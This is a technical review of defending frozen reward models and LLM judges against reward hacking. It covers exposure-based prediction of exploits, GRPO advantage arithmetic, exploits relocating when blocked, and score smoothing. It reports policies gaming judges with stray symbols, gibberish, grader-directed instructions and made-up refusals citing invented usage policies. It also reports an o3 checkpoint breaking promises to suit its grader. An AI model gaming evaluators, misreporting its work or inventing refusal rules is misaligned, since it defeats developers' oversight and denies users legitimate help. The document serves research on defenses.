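# Defending fixed reward models and LLM judges at the time of use

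## What frozen evaluators are and why they are defended at the time of use

An automatic evaluator is a model that scores other models' answers or chooses between them. Language model developers rely on evaluators when a simple rule cannot check an answer, such as medical advice, an essay, or a correct mathematical result in an unexpected form. People could grade such answers, but not at the volume that training requires. Each training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) needed 76,800 scores, and those runs were small.

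Some features of an answer, such as its length or a stock phrase, may raise an evaluator's score without making the answer better. Such a feature is called an exploit. Developers can respond by training the evaluator further, or they can leave its weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets) unchanged and instead change the text it receives, its instructions, or how its scores are handled. An evaluator whose weights stay fixed while its scores are in use is called a frozen evaluator, and these changes around it are called defenses at the time of use.

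### Reward models, LLM judges and rubrics

A reward model is a network that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. For example, the input might be "Why is the sky blue?" with a paragraph on the scattering of light, and the output 1.8. Developers train it on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a mark on the better one. The usual training method converts the difference between two scores into a probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$:

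$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Training then adjusts the weights until the marked answers get high probabilities. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. A score of 1.8 means little alone, but an answer with that score has a 73% chance of being preferred over one that scores 0.8.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between answers. For example, given an instruction to grade from 0 to 9, a question and an answer, it might output "7". Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $X_n$ is the $n$ answers under review and $C$ is the context (the instructions, criteria and examples in the prompt). The judge can grade one answer (pointwise), compare two (pairwise) or rank more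 than two. The weights stay fixed during use, but the context can change with every call. Instead of taking the printed digit as the score, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, averaged the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so a judge with 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 returns 7.4.

A rubric breaks the grade into a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. For example, given an answer about chest pain and the criterion "tells the reader to call an ambulance", the judge might output "met". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. Ignoring signs, the reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria met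 and the undesirable criteria avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria. If the weights are 5, 3 and −2, an answer that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

### Three uses of the score

The simplest use of an evaluator is to select among answers. In best-of-N, a model, called the policy, writes N answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. The policy's weights do not change, but a larger N still selects more strongly for whatever the evaluator scores highly, including flaws.

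Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt; later experiments often use 8.
2. The evaluator scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
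4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A limit on the size of each update, and often a penalty for drifting from a reference model, keep the change gradual.

Because the advantage is relative, the same score can have very different effects. If the judge accepts one of eight answers to a hard problem (score 1) and rejects the other seven (score 0), the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.6. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each of those six gets about 0.6. The lone accepted answer gets the same advantage whether it is correct or exploits the judge. If all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

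In the third use, the evaluator ranks submissions from people who want to rank high, such as contest entries, models on a public benchmark, or candidates for a contract. The evaluator's operator does not control the optimizer and may not know that there is one. Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Liu and colleagues trained a policy from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, against a different judge and then entered it in Arena-Hard. The policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models. It did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade the request, and adding an assessment that called the refusal appropriate.

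### Proxy scores, gold scores and overoptimization

The proxy score is the score being optimized. A gold score is a better measure of quality that the optimizer does not see, such as human ratings, an exact check or the verdict of a much stronger model. Researchers detect exploitation by tracking both scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurement on which most later work builds. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the humans. Its scores labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which 10% served as a test set, and the authors trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score went on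 rising while the gold score leveled off and fell. Simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much early optimization raises the gold score, and $\beta$ reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. The best-of-N curve was chosen from data up to N = 1,000, and a run up to N = 60,000 then confirmed it.

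Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the gold score still rises, but more slowly because part of the selection is wasted on noise.

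The pattern persists with current evaluators. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers against rubrics, and checked the policy with a panel of three frontier models. The training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then flattened. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, did the grading, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close together, and the HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training.

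A proxy can be wrong without causing the gold score in such curves to decline. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that is off by a constant still ranks all answers correctly. Exploitation can also leave the gold score flat. In a production case that Wahi reports, a change to a system's prompt raised the judge's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change. The gold score itself can be unreliable because it usually comes from another model. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave high grades to the invented refusals too. A gold score that rises with the proxy is therefore weak evidence of quality when both come from similar models.

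### Why the evaluator is left unchanged

Many users have no access to the model's weights. They send text to a company's API and get text back, as with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 above, and the company decides whether and how the model can be retrained. Users can replace a weak judge with a strong one, but the strong one costs more per call, which Mahmoud and colleagues give as part of the reason cheap judges remain common in training.

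Those who do hold the weights need new labels, and the benefit of more labels shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity by only about a quarter. Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers help more than additional labels on old ones, but their benefit is also limited. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the reward model every round reduced overoptimization, but the improvements leveled off after about three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

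Keeping the evaluator fixed also keeps its scores comparable over time. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a 1.8 from a retrained version is not equivalent to a 1.8 from the old one. Gao and colleagues had to recenter every model's scores before they could compare them. A leaderboard operator who changes the judge has to rescore every earlier entry or give up comparing this year's results with last year's.

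Retraining can also introduce flaws. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small judge of mathematical answers. On cases that a rule-based checker had not accepted, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of correct answers it recognized, from 0.49 to 0.62. But when the tuned judge was used in reinforcement learning, the policy was collecting rewards for a single "{" or for long gibberish after about 450 iterations, and the gold reward, assigned by GPT-4o, fell steeply. Training with the untuned judge showed no such collapse. Lyu and colleagues later compared the same two judges and found that the tuned one accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. Retraining does not always have this effect. Huang and colleagues also tested xVerify-3B-Ia, another fine-tuned judge, which gives its verdict without writing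 out any reasoning. It rejected nearly all the exploits they tried, and its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward.

Adversarial retraining is the serious alternative because it actively searches for flaws. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They pair about 1,000 of these answers, marked as rejected, with ordinary good answers, add the pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the hardened model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. The method needed no extra human labels, and accuracy on a standard test rose slightly. It used about three times the computation,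 672 GPU-hours against 224. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, and the search misses any exploit that both reward models score highly. If a team owns the weights and has enough computing capacity, this evidence favors retraining at least once before freezing the evaluator.

### What may change and what may not

A use-time defense leaves the evaluator's weights fixed, but the policy may continue training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, one policy model plays both sides of a debate and learns from both roles, while the smaller model that judges the debate receives no updates. The system may also include small helper models, such as a classifier that screens answers before the judge reads them. Methods that update the evaluator alongside the policy are not use-time defenses. *DeepSeekMath* described one such method,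 a variant of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) covers several recent successors.

Even with fixed weights, much about an evaluator can change, because its scores also depend on the prompt and on the program that reads its output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote a judge's prompt, but not its weights, to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without any ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 every time. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimizer adopted the placeholder prompt.

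Defenses use the same freedom and can act at six points. An optimizer that targets the defended score can adapt to any of these defenses, sometimes by switching to another exploit.

- Input: alter the answer before the evaluator reads it, for example by paraphrasing it or stripping its formatting.
- Prompt: change the judge's instructions or rubric, either once or from call to call.
- Score: round, clip or cap the number that comes out.
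- Aggregation: combine scores from several altered copies of the answer, or from several evaluators.
- Refusal: withhold the score, or give the lowest one, when an answer looks like an attack or lies too far from what the evaluator knows.
- Optimization pressure: use a smaller N, stop training earlier, or penalize distance from the original policy.

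## How an optimizer finds a flaw, and what counts as resisting it

A defense changes which bad answers an evaluator accepts, but whether a policy exploits a flaw also depends on how often the policy writes answers that trigger it. An absurd answer that the judge always accepts does no harm to training if the policy never writes it, while a flaw that fools the judge only half the time can still spoil the run if the policy triggers it often from the start. The most direct evidence on how these two rates combine comes from Lyu and colleagues, who trained a small policy against seven LLM judges and calculated before each run which flaw it would exploit first.

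### Exposure

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the policy already produces at least occasionally. For a bad pattern to spread, the policy has to write it and the judge has to accept it. The share of the policy's answers that show the pattern is its propensity, $p$. The share of those answers that the judge accepts is its false-positive rate, FPR. Multiplying both by the number of answers per training step, $N$, gives the pattern's exposure:

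$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Exposure to a bad pattern is the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern in one training step at the start of a run. Suppose a run uses 256 answers per step and the policy sometimes produces two bad patterns, A and B.

| Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no defense | 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
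| A, with a defense aimed at it | 4% | 10% | 1.0 |
| B, with or without that defense | 1.2% | 80% | 2.5 |

Without a defense, A has the higher exposure even though the judge accepts B more readily. The defense cuts A's exposure to 1.0, below B's 2.5. On a fixed test set made of pattern A, the defense would look very successful because the false-positive rate fell by five-sixths. In training, the policy still has a flaw to exploit, and it earns rewards for doing so at about two-fifths of the old rate. The same calculation applies to defenses that vary the judge's instructions from call to call, as Rubric Dropout does with rubric criteria, using the average false-positive rate over all the versions.

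### Thirty-six training runs

Lyu and colleagues tested this account on math problems with whole-number answers. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. Each run lasted 300 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. A rule-based program provided the gold score by comparing the final answer with the reference. They also tracked 14 families of bad answers from earlier publications, including stray punctuation, random characters, instructions addressed to the grader and bare claims that the answer is right.

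On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given an exposure below 0.03. The authors therefore raised the propensities by briefly fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, with some replaced by bad ones. Each of the 14 families of patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every family appeared once at each share. Because the shares did not depend on what the judges accepted, the design separates the effect of propensity from that of the false-positive rate.

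Before training, the authors measured both. They sampled 4,000 answers from each version of the policy on each set of problems and tested each judge on one fixed example per family across 471 problems. During training, they counted a family as exploited if its share of wrong but accepted answers was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row.

There were 36 main runs. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, hard and easy problems, and the three versions of the policy, nine used three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls without any planted bad answers. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table compares how well four measures, all available before training, predicted exploitation.

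| Measure taken before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It is calculated on the 24 runs with the original four judges. The false-positive rate alone does quite well, because a pattern the judge never accepts can safely be ruled out. It is much worse at predicting which of several accepted patterns will be exploited first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The AUROC for accuracy is below 0.5 because more accurate judges were, if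 anything, exploited more, although four judges are too few to establish a trend.

A more accurate judge can be exploited more often. The fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues, whose training had made it more lenient toward some bad answers, had an accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 0.933 for the model it came from. Policies trained on hard problems exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one. Both judges faced the same three starting policies, so the difference came from what the judges accepted. The original model's highest exposure was large enough to predict exploitation for only one of the three policies, the one that did exploit it.

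Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. If it takes a roughly fixed number of rewarded answers for a pattern to take over, the waiting time should be inversely proportional to exposure. The 12 first exploits fit this closely:

$$t \approx \frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

where $t$ is the training step at which exploitation begins. In the example above, pattern A without a defense would take hold at about step 43. With the defense, B would take hold at about step 110. The fit has a wide margin: its 90% prediction window runs from roughly half the predicted step to nearly twice that step.

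In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. Of the 13 hard-problem runs in which at least one pattern reached that level, 12 ended in exploitation. This threshold is specific to these settings and this run length, and there is no evidence that it would apply to another policy or learning rate.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

All 12 of the exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved in five to seven of eight, the policy adopted none of the bad patterns during training, even those with an exposure of 9.4. The judges were no more lenient on the hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the bad patterns in both sets early in training.

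The difference arises when GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Let $q$ be the share of answers in a group of eight that the judge accepts. With scores of 1 and 0, the advantage of an accepted answer works out to:

$$\hat{A} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The factor of 7/8 comes from dividing by seven rather than eight when estimating the variance, which makes the values slightly smaller than in the earlier GRPO example. An accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.9 when $q$ is 20% and 0.7 when $q$ is 65%. Those acceptance rates are close to what Lyu and colleagues observed for the vulnerable judges in the first ten steps, 19% to 23% on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as hard on a hard problem as on an easy one. A GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would give advantages of about 0.8 and 0.35, a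 similar relative gap.

The rejected answers matter too, because their advantages are negative. A pattern grows on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. The authors combined this condition with propensity in a second score:

$$p \times \frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, with an AUROC of 0.993, mainly because it gives low values to patterns on easy problems.

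The formula also shows that a defense doesn't have to reduce the false-positive rate to zero. In the example, suppose the judge accepts 20% of the policy's answers overall. If a defense cuts the acceptance rate of pattern A from 60% to 10%, the score for A turns negative and training makes the pattern rarer. On easy problems, where the overall acceptance rate is 65%, A would not grow even without a defense. The rate a defense must reach changes during training, however, because $q$ changes with the policy.

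Difficulty may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of problems, because the sets also came from different sources in different proportions. The authors did not train on sets drawn from one source. But the direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic of GRPO, and a defense tested only on prompts the policy usually solves will look safer than it is.

### Blocking one pattern

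Lyu and colleagues came close to a direct experiment on use-time defenses when they repeated four of the hard-problem runs with an added rule that rejected every answer showing one chosen pattern. All other answers still went to the judge, and each run kept the same judge, starting policy and random seed. Such a rule is an ideal narrow defense because it reduces the false-positive rate for that pattern to zero and changes nothing else.

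In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. A developer who had tested the judge on a list of bad answers would probably have blocked that pattern first. The policy still exploited the pattern it had exploited in the original run, because the blocked pattern had never had the highest exposure.

In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different one, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. When the judge was the fine-tuned verifier, the new pattern was the one with the next-highest exposure, as predicted. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge, the prediction failed, and the policy exploited the pattern with the third-highest exposure. The predicted pattern had a false-positive rate of 30%, barely above the 26% at which that judge accepted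 the starting policy's answers in general, so the policy gained little from it.

This is a clear case of relocation. The defense worked perfectly on its target but delayed exploitation by 3% to 7% of the run. The length of the delay probably depended largely on the experiment's design. Fine-tuning had planted 14 bad patterns in each policy, so there was always another pattern with high exposure to replace the blocked one. A policy with one common flaw and negligible rates of all others might take far longer to find a replacement, or might not find one within the run. Four runs are also too few to establish a typical delay.

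### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it gives little information about what happens after the first exploit takes hold. In six of the runs, a second exploit took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

This follows from the advantage formula. Early in a hard-problem run, the judge accepts about a fifth of all answers, so a pattern with a 60% acceptance rate earns an advantage, and the pattern that collects rewards fastest spreads. Once most answers in each group show that pattern, the group's mean acceptance rate approaches 60%. Repeating the pattern then no longer earns an advantage on average, but a pattern with a 90% acceptance rate does. This second pattern can spread even if it starts out very rare, provided the policy still produces it.

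Runs with only two planted patterns show the sequence clearly. In one, the judge accepted 61% of answers with the first pattern and 90% of those with the second, but the policy produced the first more than five times as often. The policy exploited the first pattern at step 50, and the second took hold at step 70. In another run with the same patterns and judge, the second pattern had disappeared from the policy's answers by the time it could have gained, and the policy exploited the first until the end. In the three two-pattern runs with a takeover, the second pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Before training, the second pattern's exposure in these three runs was between 0.9 and 1.5, below the level that predicted exploitation in the main runs.

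A defense that leaves a rare but reliably accepted flaw can therefore look successful in a short run. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* reproduces this effect in a much simpler setting. In its simulated policy, an honest approach solves 80% of tasks and a hack always earns the full reward. The size of each update is again the probability of an action times its advantage. When the hack starts out rare enough, the policy first learns the honest approach. Further training then moves it to the hack, because only the hack earns the remaining 20% of the reward. With small samples, identical starting policies can also end up behaving differently, depending on which actions they happen to try in the first few steps. The model has three possible actions and no language, so it can illustrate the mechanism but not predict how many steps a real run would need.

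### How far the result generalizes

The seeding is the main reason for caution about the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. In the main runs, bad examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than one would expect in practice. Lyu and colleagues partly addressed this with six runs in which just two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that predictions based on exposure favored one pattern, while predictions based on a single factor, either propensity or false-positive rate, favored the other. The exposure-based prediction was correct in all six runs, but exploitation began earlier than the timing formula predicted, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation.

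The experiments also covered only one small policy, one kind of problem and a list of known patterns, and a larger policy could find new flaws that the detectors would miss. The 12 exploited main runs shared only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. A judge's acceptance rate for a single test string differed from the average for that string's family by as much as 67 percentage points, so a developer who wants to estimate exposure has to test the evaluator on what the policy actually writes.

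Evidence for the same mechanism at a much larger scale comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The company's researchers borrowed an equation from population genetics to forecast how common a behavior would become during GRPO training:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

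Here $\pi$ is the share of answers that show the behavior, $L$ is the log-odds of that share, and $g$ is how far the behavior's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes the training recipe, and the researchers fitted it once, on one completed run. Growth depends on prevalence times advantage, as in the smaller experiments. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is about 0.01 when 1% of answers show a behavior and 0.25 when half of them do, so a rare exploit grows slowly at first and then accelerates.

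The researchers measured $\pi$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups of scored answers before training. Across 318 training runs, forecasts from the related equation for rewards had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gain in each part of the reward. A simpler predictor, the best score the starting policy could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The behavior equation also forecast whether unwanted habits, such as heavy use of templates and needless formatting, would grow or shrink under different reward functions, and Reflection AI used these forecasts to design filters and changes to the reward. Existing graders could already detect these habits, and the correlation concerns rewards in general rather than which exploit comes first. Still, the results make it unlikely that the product rule holds only for 1.5-billion-parameter policies.

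*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead injects known biases into a rubric judge, which makes it possible to locate the step at which exploitation starts. It separates how easily a policy discovers a bias from how strongly the policy can exploit it afterward. That distinction fits the later takeovers, in which the flaw the policy found first rarely had the highest acceptance.

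A capable policy may also aim deliberately at whatever it believes the grader rewards, rather than only finding flaws by chance. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise 87% of the time after learning that its grader rewarded task completion, but 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

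### Selection without training

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy's probability $p$ of producing an answer with the pattern. A larger N raises only the chance that at least one candidate shows the pattern, which is $1-(1-p)^N$. A pattern in 0.5% of answers appears in about 8% of batches of 16, 39% of batches of 100 and over 99% of batches of 1,000.

Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs. The one that occurs 0.5% of the time has the highest proxy score, 1.0, but a true quality of only 0.1. As N grows, the average true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.1 as the flawed output is selected from nearly every batch. The numbers are invented, but they show why a flaw too rare to affect a judge's measured accuracy can determine the result of a large search. In a second version, the proxy overrates an output that already makes up half of the policy's answers,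 and quality falls as soon as selection begins.

When a judge returns only accept or reject, an accepted exploit ties with every correct answer the judge accepts. With nine accepted correct answers and one accepted exploit, a program that breaks ties at random picks the exploit a tenth of the time. When no candidate is correct, it picks the exploit every time. Hard prompts are therefore riskier for selection too, even though selection doesn't use GRPO's advantages.

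### Resisted, delayed or relocated

Given an optimizer that works on the defended score, a defense can have three outcomes worth distinguishing.

- Resisted within a stated budget: for a given number of training steps or samples, the optimizer does not settle on any exploit, and the gold score keeps pace with the proxy score.
- Delayed: the optimizer settles on an exploit, but needs more steps or samples to do so than it would without the defense.
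- Relocated: the exploit that the defense targets stays rare, but the optimizer settles on another.

A claim of resistance should state a budget, because a finite test can only rule out exploitation up to the point where it stopped. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, one judge, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and none of its six runs showed exploitation. This shows resistance over 300 steps to a small policy with a known set of flaws. Delaying exploitation can be just as useful in practice as preventing it if training will end before exploitation begins. For example, a defense that delays exploitation from step 100 to step 200 is enough for a run of 150 steps but not for a run of 300.

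Delay and relocation often occur together, as in the two runs where the rule blocked the leading pattern. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) also saw both in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained policies to earn points in simulated rule systems modeled on real ones, such as airline fares and drug patents. Whenever a policy found a profitable loophole, the researchers' program wrote a patch against it, and later strategies that violated the patch earned nothing. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the discovery of the first loophole, but the policy still found most of the loopholes that real regulators had once had to close.

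The researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of these rule systems. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Many of the later strategies used the same mechanism as earlier ones, adapted to the wording of the patch. This setup pushes the policy toward new loopholes harder than most training does, because it removes the reward for old ones and gives extra reward for beating the previous best score. The flaws were also in written rules rather than in a judge. Still, the results suggest that a defense's list of forbidden patterns may never be complete, even if it keeps growing.

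### A fair test of a defense

Testing whether a defense resists an optimizer requires letting the optimizer work on the defended score. A common alternative is to collect bad answers that fooled the original evaluator and check how many still fool the defended one. This measures the change in the false-positive rate for old patterns, but it cannot reveal which pattern the optimizer will find next. The same problem has recurred in research on jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had originally reported near-zero failure. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) raises a related problem with reward models, that many defenses either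 assume the developer knows the flaw in advance or act as one-time repairs with no monitoring afterward.

A test also needs a gold measure that does not share the evaluator's flaws. Detectors for known exploits can show whether a blocked pattern has come back, but if the optimizer moves to an unknown pattern, the change appears only as a gap between the proxy and gold scores. Wahi points out that new test questions and a new evaluator provide different kinds of independence. New questions graded by the same judge can show that a policy has memorized its training cases, but they cannot expose a shortcut that works on every question. The gold measure can also lose its independence if developers repeatedly use it to choose settings, because those choices carry information about it into the system.

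A rule-based checker is enough for math problems. The one Lyu and colleagues used agreed with a blind manual check on 195 of 200 answers. Open-ended answers usually need human raters. While training its model, Reflection AI collected new human ratings every two weeks on answers from the latest checkpoints, with five raters for each pair of answers. The raters cared most about coverage of the question at first, and more about focus as the policy improved, so ratings from the start of a run may be a poor guide to answers from the end. With the company's first training recipe for conversation, scores on a separate evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The training reward alone could not have revealed this. With the final recipe, the separate evaluation predicted that the model would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival, and it won 56.3% when human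 raters judged.

A comparison of the defended and undefended evaluators should hold accuracy on ordinary answers constant, because any judge can lower its false-positive rate by rejecting more of everything, down to zero if it rejects every answer. The simplest control is to make the undefended judge stricter until it accepts the same share of correct answers as the defended one, and then compare how well each resists exploitation. Over-rejection also causes a problem specific to GRPO. If a defense rejects good answers and the acceptance rate on a set of prompts falls from 20% to 10%, the advantage of each accepted answer rises from 1.9 to 2.8. Training then reinforces answers that exploit the remaining flaws more strongly, as it would on harder prompts.

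Testing a defense takes several runs, each long enough to show later takeovers. A sensible minimum length is the number of steps planned for the real run, since the gap between a first exploit and its successor ranged from 10 to 130 steps even in one small set of experiments. Three runs without exploitation are weak evidence, because a defense that fails in 60% of runs would still pass three in a row about 6% of the time. Ten clean runs lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 26% with 95% confidence. Where possible, the runs should start from different versions of the policy, because runs from the same version share its tendencies.

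Before using that much computation, a developer can estimate exposure with and without the defense. Lyu and colleagues did this with samples amounting to about 5% of the answers in a single training run, though they also had to test the judge. The estimate shows which pattern is likely to lead once the defense is in place, and it can rule out a defense that leaves the leading pattern untouched. It cannot replace the training run, because it covers only the start of training and only patterns the developer has thought to look for.

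Published results can be compared only if they state what counted as a failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, says reports of reward hacking should give the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding that something is an exploit, and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. Reports on a use-time defense should also give the step or sample count at which exploitation began and name the pattern that took over.

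## Altering the answer and averaging the scores

Smoothing replaces the evaluator's score for an answer with the average, median or majority vote of its scores for several randomly altered copies. This helps against exploits that depend on exact wording. A string of odd characters may raise a score until one character changes, whereas a clear and correct explanation usually remains so after a typo or a reworded sentence. A feature that most alterations destroy adds little to the combined score.

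### How smoothing works

To smooth the score of one answer, a program takes three steps:

1. It makes several copies of the answer and alters each one at random.
2. It sends each copy to the evaluator with the original question and instructions.
3. It combines the scores into one.

The alterations can be small, such as swapped characters or dropped words, or a second language model can paraphrase the whole answer. If the program has access to the evaluator's internals, it can instead add random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers the evaluator uses to represent each token (a word or piece of a word).

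Suppose a reward model gives five altered copies the scores 1.2, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1 and 4.0. The mean is 1.8 and the median is 1.3, so the median ignores the one copy in which an exploit may have survived. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the program takes a majority vote. In the case of the mean, the smoothed score is

$$\bar r(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_T\,[\,r(x, T(y))\,]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the evaluator's ordinary score and $T$ a random alteration. Averaging over five or ten copies gives an estimate of this quantity.

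Two related methods vary how the evaluator processes the answer. Re-tokenization, one of the judge defenses in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), changes how the text is split into tokens without changing its characters. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of the evaluator's units during scoring.

### What the certificate guarantees

For classifiers that take numbers as input, such as image classifiers, smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input number, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent class. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every input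 within a distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

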